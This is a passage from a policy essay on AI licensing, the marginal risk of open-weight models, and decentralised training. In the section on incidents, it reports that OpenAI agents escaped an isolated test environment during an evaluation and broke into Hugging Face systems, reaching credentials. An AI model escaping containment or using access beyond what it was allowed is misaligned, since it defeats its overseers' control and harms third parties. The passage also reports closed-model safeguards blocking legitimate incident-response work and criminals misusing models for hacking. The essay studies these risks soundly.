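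But the threat to the leaders comes from companies that have just raised enough money to cross the compute threshold, as Anthropic did within a few years of its founding in 2021, not from the firms below it. Such a company would first deal with the licensing authority just as it became a serious competitor, while the incumbents would already know the officials.

Fees wouldn't stop such a company, but delay and uncertainty might. Suppose permission to train is worth $V$ to it after it has paid for the run itself. It prepares an application at a cost of $F$, waits $w$ days at a cost of $c$ a day, and gets the licence with probability $p$. Applying is worthwhile only if

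$$pV > F + cw.$$

Renting 16,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $768,000 a day. A $1 million application therefore costs as much as about 31 hours of waiting, while a 90-day wait with the chips idle costs $69 million, half the cost of the whole run. If $V$ is $200 million and approval is immediate and certain, the application costs only 0.5% of that value. With a 90-day wait, the expected gain falls to $30 million if the chance of approval is one in two, and disappears if it is one in three.

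A large laboratory waiting for a licence can use its chips to serve customers or train a smaller model. The startup can wait until it has the licence to rent the cluster, but by then someone else may have taken the chips. The rule therefore costs the newcomer more, even if regulators apply it equally to both.

Officials may not apply compute-threshold licensing entirely fairly. The government has already taken a share of the revenue from chip exports it licenses. Export officials also handed their investigation of Megaspeed to the Justice Department after Nvidia's legal team contacted them, according to press reports that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Fixed deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal would leave officials less room to bargain over training licences, but only if officials followed those rules.

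Discretion could also work against the incumbents. Jayapal's charters would forbid a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, which would break up Google's current AI business. But AI startups often reach a valuation of $1 billion before they earn much money. At that point Congress would decide on their charters instead of an agency, and Google has far more experience winning votes in Congress than a young startup does.

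### Separate answers for licences and lighter duties

A licence to train above a compute threshold would probably favour the largest developers, because delay hurts newcomers more and officials could withhold permission for reasons of their own. The size of the effect is a guess. Evidence from banking suggests that licences do less harm than people think, and the price of compute already keeps nearly everyone out. A challenger would face the same $140 million bill even if there were no AI laws. A licence would do the most harm to competition among the few companies that can pay that much, and it would nearly prohibit training without permission at that scale.

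There is little evidence that the duties now in law, which are lighter than licensing, entrench the largest developers. The American laws put most of the cost on companies with over $500 million in revenue, which, if anything, slightly helps their smaller rivals. The European law gives more reason for concern because its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one and it takes no account of revenue.

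Audits could become a barrier for companies that grow quickly. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent auditor with experience of frontier safety, and a developer that becomes large after that will have 90 days to get one. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, and the established laboratories may already have hired those that do.

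## Capability tests and incidents: what open release spreads

Rules that slow AI developers down are worth their cost only if the models they hold back would do harm. Critics of distributed AI mostly fear that it will give hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons abilities they now lack. Testing that fear requires a comparison, because hackers already have tools and anyone can read a biology textbook. Marginal risk is the harm that a released model adds to what people could already do with other models, the internet and expert help. If $R_1$ is the expected harm with the model published and $R_0$ the expected harm without it, the marginal risk is

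$$R_1 - R_0.$$

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues based a method of assessment on this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defences, gathers evidence of what the release adds, asks how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and found too little evidence to determine how much open models added to the risk.

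The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on the choice of baseline, $R_0$. A strong open model adds a lot of risk compared with the internet of 2020, but almost none compared with a similar open model released last month. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk grows a great deal. Assessing open release as a policy therefore requires a fixed baseline, even if assessing a single model doesn't.

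### Open and closed models on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded novice, and the hardest need someone with ten years' experience. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

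GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A full run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either version of Opus.

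AISI warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities, so the result isn't evidence of a similar lag in biology. It also doesn't predict how soon open models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose abilities jumped well ahead of their predecessors' in April 2026. The next open model tested, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still far behind. In a joint evaluation, CAISI and AISI found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

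Kimi K3 can therefore attack a small, badly defended network if somebody gives it a way in. Real companies are harder targets than the range, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

The testers disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards for this comparison. Ordinary customers would still face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work. An open model may therefore add more to a criminal's abilities than its rank suggests, because the closed models ranked above it would refuse some of his requests.

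### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

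Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the others), and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of the models' helpfulness fell over the weeks.

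This null result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests that a huge benefit to novices is unlikely, at least with those models, but a moderate one is still possible.

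Those models are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and the newest they could use came out in August 2025. All were closed models, but the developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is a rough guide to what an unrestricted open model of similar ability would offer. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't estimate the worst case. They also suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, in which case a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

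### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, and nobody can withdraw those weights. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a test of this approach on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering out text on hazardous biology took less than 1% of the training compute and suppressed the relevant knowledge about as well as existing safeguards added after training. Filtering couldn't stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt, so the paper recommends combining it with other safeguards.

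Filtering is much harder to undo than those later safeguards, but undoing it is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that reversing the protection in the 6.9-billion-parameter models would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data. For their own experiment, they trained specialised models of up to 3 billion parameters to learn patterns in proteins, with and without viral proteins in the data. Biologists use such models in research, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

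As the models grew, those trained on filtered data improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. A developer could thus withhold some knowledge of viruses with almost no effect on most users. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and for several others the filter made little measurable difference. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

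The filter still stops people who lack the data or don't know how to retrain a model, and they may be most of those who would misuse it. It is much less effective against a competent laboratory. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a newer technique that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users.

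### The record of incidents

Several of the gravest AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved closed models. If published weights were the main danger, we might expect open models to dominate the record of serious incidents. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing open models, but the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the break-in had happened during an evaluation of its models, and Fortune (2026) reported that these included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. As Willison explains, the agents had escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment. The attack happened even though OpenAI had sole control of the weights.

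People have also misused closed models deliberately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used Claude in thefts from several companies, and one breach of a software supplier gave them data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic also reported five cases of biological research that might have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Those cases are harder to interpret because, as Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* points out, the people involved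 were working scientists and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm.

Developers can see how people use the models they host but seldom see what happens to downloaded ones, so this record doesn't show that open models are safer. Requests to Anthropic's hosted models pass through its own computers, which allowed it to study 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Z.ai can't see what someone does with GLM-5.2 on a private server. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones. If developers detect half of the first group and investigators trace one in a hundred of the second, the public record will include 50 attacks with hosted models and one with a downloaded model.

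Investigators who start with evidence from the victim often can't identify the AI model the attacker used. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes malware used by an extortion group and probably written by an AI model. IBM's researchers couldn't determine which model, though the modest quality of the code suggested a less advanced one. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) covers an extortion campaign that an AI agent seems to have run from start to finish. The security firm Sysdig inferred the agent's role from its fast corrections and the comments it left in its code, but the article doesn't name the underlying model.

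Other attackers look for models that nobody is watching. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server, and criminals sent it their complete instructions for an automated hacking campaign. Symantec learned of the campaign only because the attackers happened to choose its decoy. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that using someone else's model makes the owner pay for the computing, hides the attackers' identity and avoids the bans a provider would impose.

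The closed-model cases do help estimate marginal risk. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the attackers it caught used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. GLM-5.2 already performs about as well as some versions of Opus on AISI's short tasks. A criminal whom Anthropic bans may therefore be able to continue with a downloaded model, and the next report of this kind would not include him.

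### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

In July 2026 technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The signatories include Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Prime Intellect, which builds decentralised training. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that broad access might just as easily favour attackers. Anthropic sells closed models, but Amodei opposes a ban on open ones and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

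In software, the Hugging Face attack supports the letter. The company's security team first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable to analyse what the intruders had done, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The team then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to SC Media, the team had more than 17,000 actions to analyse, and Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence inside the company. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software less secure.

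A developer could meet part of this need by giving verified defenders a less restricted closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Such schemes help only defenders who joined before an attack begins, and the developer can still refuse access, but they don't give attackers the same help.

The balance also depends on how quickly people repair their systems. A company can copy a software fix to millions of machines within days, so a defender who finds a flaw first can protect nearly everyone who installs updates, but many people don't install them. The JadePuffer attack exploited a flaw from 2021 and a default key the owner had never changed. Sysdig's researchers noted that AI agents can try every old vulnerability at almost no cost, which puts neglected systems in more danger. Wide access to AI could therefore make well-run companies safer and leave a badly run hospital worse off. AISI regards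 the lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but this helps only those who fix their systems during that period.

Biology looks less favourable to defenders. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case. A better model might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of patients. Defences that work against many diseases, such as Buterin's air filters, avoid some of this delay, but someone has to install them first, which publishing a model doesn't do.

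Amodei's argument concerns future models, and the trial with novices gives little sign that 2025 models had reached the point he fears. His argument is still a good reason to treat cybersecurity and biology differently. Hacking and defending a network require much the same knowledge, so removing it from a model would hinder defenders as well as attackers. In biology, the experiment with protein models suggests that developers can remove some hazardous knowledge while leaving most legitimate research unaffected. The letter's case for equal access is plausible for software, but it doesn't apply to the knowledge needed to make a pathogen.

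### Published weights and decentralised training

All of this evidence concerns the publication of weights, which doesn't require decentralised training. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are companies that chose to publish their models' weights. A decentralised network could in principle keep its weights private if no contributor held a complete copy. None of these tests or incidents involves a model that a decentralised network trained, so they don't show harm from decentralised training itself.

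Such training could still add its own hazards. A company can filter its training data, test a model before release and cancel the release if the results are alarming. In a permissionless network, there may be nobody with the authority to do any of this, and contributors may already hold the weights by the time anyone runs a test. If more parties could train strong models, it would also be more likely that one of them would release a model the others judged too dangerous, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

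How much risk a network's model adds depends on which models companies release openly. As long as those are better than what the networks can train, an attacker gains little from a network's model. If companies stopped releasing them, perhaps because a government forbade it, a network that could train a strong model might become the only public source of new capabilities. Its model would then add the most risk, for the same reason that decentralists would value it most.

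## Training runs: what distributed compute has produced

Whether a decentralised network could train a strong model depends first on how quickly its machines can exchange data. In training, a chip runs a batch of text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were, and computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust each parameter. When many chips share the work, each processes part of the batch, and they must average their gradients before any of them can begin the next step. A training run may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times, and at each step the other chips must wait for the slowest one.

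Data centres keep the waits short with very fast connections. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the links between servers at tens of gigabytes a second, roughly a thousand times faster than a good home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, in the ordinary way over links of 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years, because each of its roughly 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

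Machines also fail. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta owned the cluster, so it could replace broken parts and restart from a saved copy. When the machines in a network belong to strangers, some drop out all the time, and no one can order the owners to replace them.

### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same parameters $\theta$ and trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data, which takes site $i$ to $\theta_i$. The $k$ sites then average their changes and apply the result to the shared model:

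$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta - \theta_i)$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo itself also adds momentum, which carries over part of the direction of previous rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that the sites could take up to 500 steps alone with only a small loss of quality, so the sites exchanged data 500 times less often.

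The exchanges can also be smaller. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) had each site train for 100 steps between exchanges and rounded every 32-bit value to 8 bits, which together cut communication by a factor of 400. Later methods send only the largest changes. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next round, so a small change that persists eventually grows large enough to send.

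For example, take a model with 72 billion parameters. As 16-bit numbers, one site's changes fill 144 gigabytes, and at 100 megabits a second they take

$$\frac{144\times10^{9}\times 8}{100\times10^{6}} = 11{,}520\ \text{seconds},$$

or 3.2 hours, to send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model of this size with a much shorter summary. Out of every 4,096 values, a site sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That makes 896 bits instead of 65,536, so the 144 gigabytes shrink to about 2 and take a little over two and a half minutes. Lidin and colleagues give the compression as more than 146 times, but that is relative to 32-bit numbers. Relative to 16-bit numbers it is 73 times.

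Each site also has to download every other site's summary. With 20 sites, this comes to about 37 gigabytes, which takes 50 minutes at the same speed, so 100 megabits a second isn't really enough. In the actual run, the sites trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds on average, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The stated limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads are too low for the sites to communicate in 70 seconds, unless they applied to each of a site's eight chips separately.

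When sites train separately, their models drift apart, and the averaged model is worse than one trained with constant contact between the sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) likewise found in a simulation that efficiency falls steeply at the largest scales.

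DiLoCo and its relatives require every site to hold the whole model, which rules out small machines. The startup Pluralis instead splits the model into stages of a few consecutive layers. Each machine holds one stage and passes its results to a machine holding the next. Avraham and colleagues compress these results about a hundredfold, and machines holding the same stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps. This lets a gaming card help train a model far too big for its memory.

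### What the runs produced

Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For Covenant-72B this gives

$$6 \times 72\times10^{9} \times 1.1\times10^{12} \approx 4.8\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The table uses the same rule for Consilience, a training run by the startup Nous Research. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The MMLU scores are from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the models under the same conditions.

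| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Contributors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (late 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30, approved in advance | MMLU 33% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved in advance | MMLU 24% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, open entry | MMLU 67% |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 machines, screened | Training loss close to a centralised run's |

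Covenant-72B is the best of these models by a wide margin. It narrowly beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, where LLaMA scored 66%, but lost to it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage (81% to 84%). LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and took nearly twice the compute to train. Covenant's method works at this scale, but it's hard to tell how much it lowers quality, because the two models learned from different data and data preparation has improved since 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

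The Pluralis run is better evidence on that point, although its model is much weaker. Avraham and colleagues also did a centralised reference run, and the distributed run's final loss, a measure of prediction error, was within a small margin of the reference run's. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. That seems a modest drop in efficiency for a network that had 607 machine departures in about five weeks.

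A large training run does not necessarily produce a capable model. Consilience used nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on MMLU. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces distributed training at 100 billion parameters, which would be a record for model size, but it is hard to judge a model's quality from its parameter count without knowing how much training it received. The newest entry in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, a 13-billion-parameter run from September 2026, was a systems test on only 62.4 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

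### Who could join

Joining INTELLECT-1 required the organisers' approval and a server with eight H100s, and the run used up to eight data centres on three continents. Covenant-72B required no approval. Instead, a program called a validator scored each site's summary, mainly by checking whether it reduced the model's errors on a sample of text, and chose which summaries to use. On average, 24 sites submitted work each round and 17 had it accepted. But each site needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips that few individuals own, and the summaries passed through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. A contributor who rents such chips still depends on the owner of a data centre, so this run spread control of the training much more widely than control of the hardware.

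Pluralis tried to move away from data centres. It accepted only consumer and workstation cards and one comparable data-centre model, the L40S, and 55% of the machines used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, which suggests a rented server rather than a home computer. Pluralis says its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud companies and from small operators on rental marketplaces. Those small operators make ownership less concentrated, even if their machines are in a data centre.

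Pluralis controlled entry to the run, although Avraham and colleagues call it permissionless. Its single admission service checked each machine, assigned it a stage and issued a credential that soon expired, so Pluralis could expel a machine by declining to renew it. Of 612 applicants, counted by internet address, 404 never got in. The service turned away most requests because the run had room for only about 60 outside machines at a time.

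Pluralis also supplied about 44 machines of its own, including all those for the first and last stages. Every batch has to pass through every stage, so the run would have stopped if Pluralis had shut its machines down. The design is meant to keep any single party from ever holding the complete weights, but Pluralis had machines on every stage and a store of saved copies, so it evidently could assemble them. Pluralis wants a network that keeps training, though more slowly, if a government revokes cloud contracts at short notice, but an order to Pluralis alone could have ended this run.

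### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier training. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that they will sustain that pace long enough, and it considers parity unlikely this decade.

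Recent runs have grown more slowly than that. The compute in the largest run increased about eightfold in the 16 months from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026. That is about 5 times a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs can't establish a trend, but growth was likely to slow because the early runs were tiny, and a small compute budget is easier to multiply by 20 than a large one. Growing 20-fold in the year after Covenant-72B would take a run of about 10^25 FLOP by March 2027.

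Epoch AI may also have overestimated the capacity of the network behind Covenant-72B, which it put at 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, or 300 times less than the largest data centres. The run's published settings imply far less. Seventeen sites, each processing 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, come to

$$\frac{6 \times 72\times10^{9} \times 17 \times 11.8\times10^{6}}{1{,}270\ \text{seconds}} \approx 7\times10^{16}$$

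operations a second. At the realistic speed used earlier for H100s, that is the work of about 170 chips. The Pluralis run, by the same reckoning, did the work of about 22. OpenAI alone was using some 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though not all for training and certainly not all for one model.

### Forecasts of catching up

Advocates base their optimism largely on Bitcoin, whose network pays people to contribute computing power. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis pointed out that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw only 240 megawatts. He concluded that networks could assemble far more computing power than any company and might therefore train the best models. Jaghouar and colleagues made a similar argument after INTELLECT-1.

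Bitcoin shows that strangers will build infrastructure on a huge scale if they are paid enough. But mining machines can't train models, and miners barely need to communicate, so adding a miner doesn't make the others less efficient. Bitcoin also pays miners in newly created coins whether or not anyone wants the calculations. A training network can pay in its own tokens, but people will presumably want those only if they expect the model to earn money. Long's power comparison is also out of date, since the hyperscalers now build individual sites of about a gigawatt.

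Epoch AI bases its cautious estimate of how far decentralised networks could grow on Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and its optimistic estimate on Bitcoin. At its peak, Folding@home could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment is worth around $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. On this basis, Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The range is wide because growth depends on whether the networks find a way to pay people.

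Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) is more confident that the gap will close and treats only the timing as an open question. The article cites Epoch AI's growth rates but omits Epoch's conclusion about this decade. It also says Pluralis trained its 8-billion-parameter model on "thousands" of chips, whereas Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributed machines over the whole run. An earlier, much shorter Pluralis run did use more than 1,700 consumer cards. The article is more persuasive about specialised models for fields such as biology or materials science, which may need expertise and good data more than enormous compute.

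Jesus Rodriguez, the founder of Sentora, disagrees and says the quality gap has widened. He and Epoch AI could both be right, since they are talking about different quantities. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 units of compute and a network uses 1. After a year at Epoch AI's growth rates, they use 5,000 and 20. The ratio has fallen from 1,000 to 250, but the shortfall has grown from 999 units to 4,980. Quality tends to follow the ratio more than the shortfall, which favours Epoch AI's way of counting. But quality also depends on the data and on what developers do after the main training, and the laboratories have been spending heavily on both. Settling the matter would require testing both kinds of model on current tests of reasoning, programming and independent work, repeatedly over several years. Most published comparisons use old models and old tests.

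### Reinforcement learning

After the main training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and further training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This work is much easier to divide among distant machines than the main training is. One group of machines can generate attempts while another updates the model, and the generating machines never need to exchange gradients.

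The machines need fresh copies of the model. A copy with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 64 gigabytes and takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. But the machines can keep working with a version a few steps out of date, and they send back only text, perhaps a few tens of kilobytes per attempt.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports the first large experiment of this kind, which trained a model with 32 billion parameters over a permissionless network. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts, which took four times as much compute as updating the model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that generating attempts often takes more than 90% of a run's time, and describes an experiment in which ordinary Apple computers generated them over the internet while a data-centre chip updated the model.

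If reinforcement learning takes up a growing part of frontier training, a growing part of the work suits a decentralised network. Judging by the numbers a network could plausibly reach, I think that improves the outlook for decentralists more than any of the compression methods does.

Refining a model over a distributed network still requires a good model to start from. INTELLECT-2 began with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model that Nous Research refined entirely over its own distributed network, on machines in several data centres, starting from ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Both networks therefore depended on a large company's decision to publish its weights. Even Prime Intellect, a pioneer of the distributed method, didn't always find it worth using, and trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

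### What a counterweight would need

The runs show that strangers can train a useful language model together over the internet, that training this way need not make the model much worse, and that the network can keep running while participants constantly leave. Few experts would have taken all of this for granted in 2023. The networks still lack compute, and how much more they need depends on what they are meant to achieve as a counterweight to concentrated computing power.

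A network would have to train near the frontier to stop a leading laboratory from gaining an overwhelming advantage. At the pace of the Covenant-72B run, 10^26 FLOP would take about 47 years. Finishing in six months would take roughly 94 times the capacity, or about 1,600 sites instead of 17, each with eight B200s. If Epoch AI's figures for the loss from adding sites hold at that scale, matching the quality of a centralised run would take about four times as much compute. At the earlier rental price of $2 per H100-hour, the cost would rise from $140 million to nearly $600 million, and it would recur with each new generation of models.

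A weaker network could still limit what a company can charge or demand. But a customer who loses access to a closed model today can turn to open-weight models from companies such as Z.ai or Moonshot. Those models are far better than anything a network has trained from scratch, so the networks' own models add almost nothing to that customer's bargaining power.

Distributed training runs could matter if companies stopped publishing their models. About 160 sites like Covenant's could complete 10^25 FLOP in six months, before allowing for the loss of efficiency, at a cost of about $14 million at the same rental price. That much compute is within a factor of a few of what was used to train GPT-4 and its contemporaries. A tenfold expansion is a plausible goal for the next few years, and it would give people a model several years behind the frontier without any company having to agree to release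 it.

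## Market data: open weights as a counterweight

Open models from companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai already give customers an alternative to closed ones. Some decentralists cite these models as evidence of demand for AI that nobody can switch off, although a single company trained each one.

Published weights might counterbalance the frontier labs by giving an alternative to users whom a company or government has refused, by limiting what the labs can charge, or by limiting the power of whoever holds the strongest system. A model that trails the frontier by a year could serve those users well but do very little to limit that power.

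### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. It uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day $d$ from 1 January to 28 May, it took the score $O_d$ of the best open model and looked for the latest date $s$ on which the leading model's score, $C_s$, was not significantly higher:

$$\text{lag}(d) = d - \max\{\,s : \Pr(O_d > C_s) \geq 0.05\,\}$$

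The probability comes from recalculating the index many times on resampled benchmark results. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in one recalculation out of twenty, so noisier scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

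Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* measures the first effect on 17 benchmarks, using the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The lag is 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, probably because developers train towards the tests they can see. However, testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host makes the model look worse than it is.

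That analysis also finds that the gap has widened since January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early leader of each. It took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 to 6 months for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. They conclude that the time halves with every era, but this rests on only two halvings. Matching an era's early leader is also easier than matching its current one, because leading companies keep releasing new models. During the third era, OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days on average.

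Other measurements cover a single model or field. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. UK AISI measured hacking ability in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a similar estimate from October.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
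|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks | 4.8 and 6 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 |
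| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 |

CAISI's figure is high partly because DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't the best open model of its month. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), it scored two points below Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. Most of the remaining disagreement is between tests that developers can practise on and tests they can't. Tests that developers can't practise on are closer to a customer's own work.

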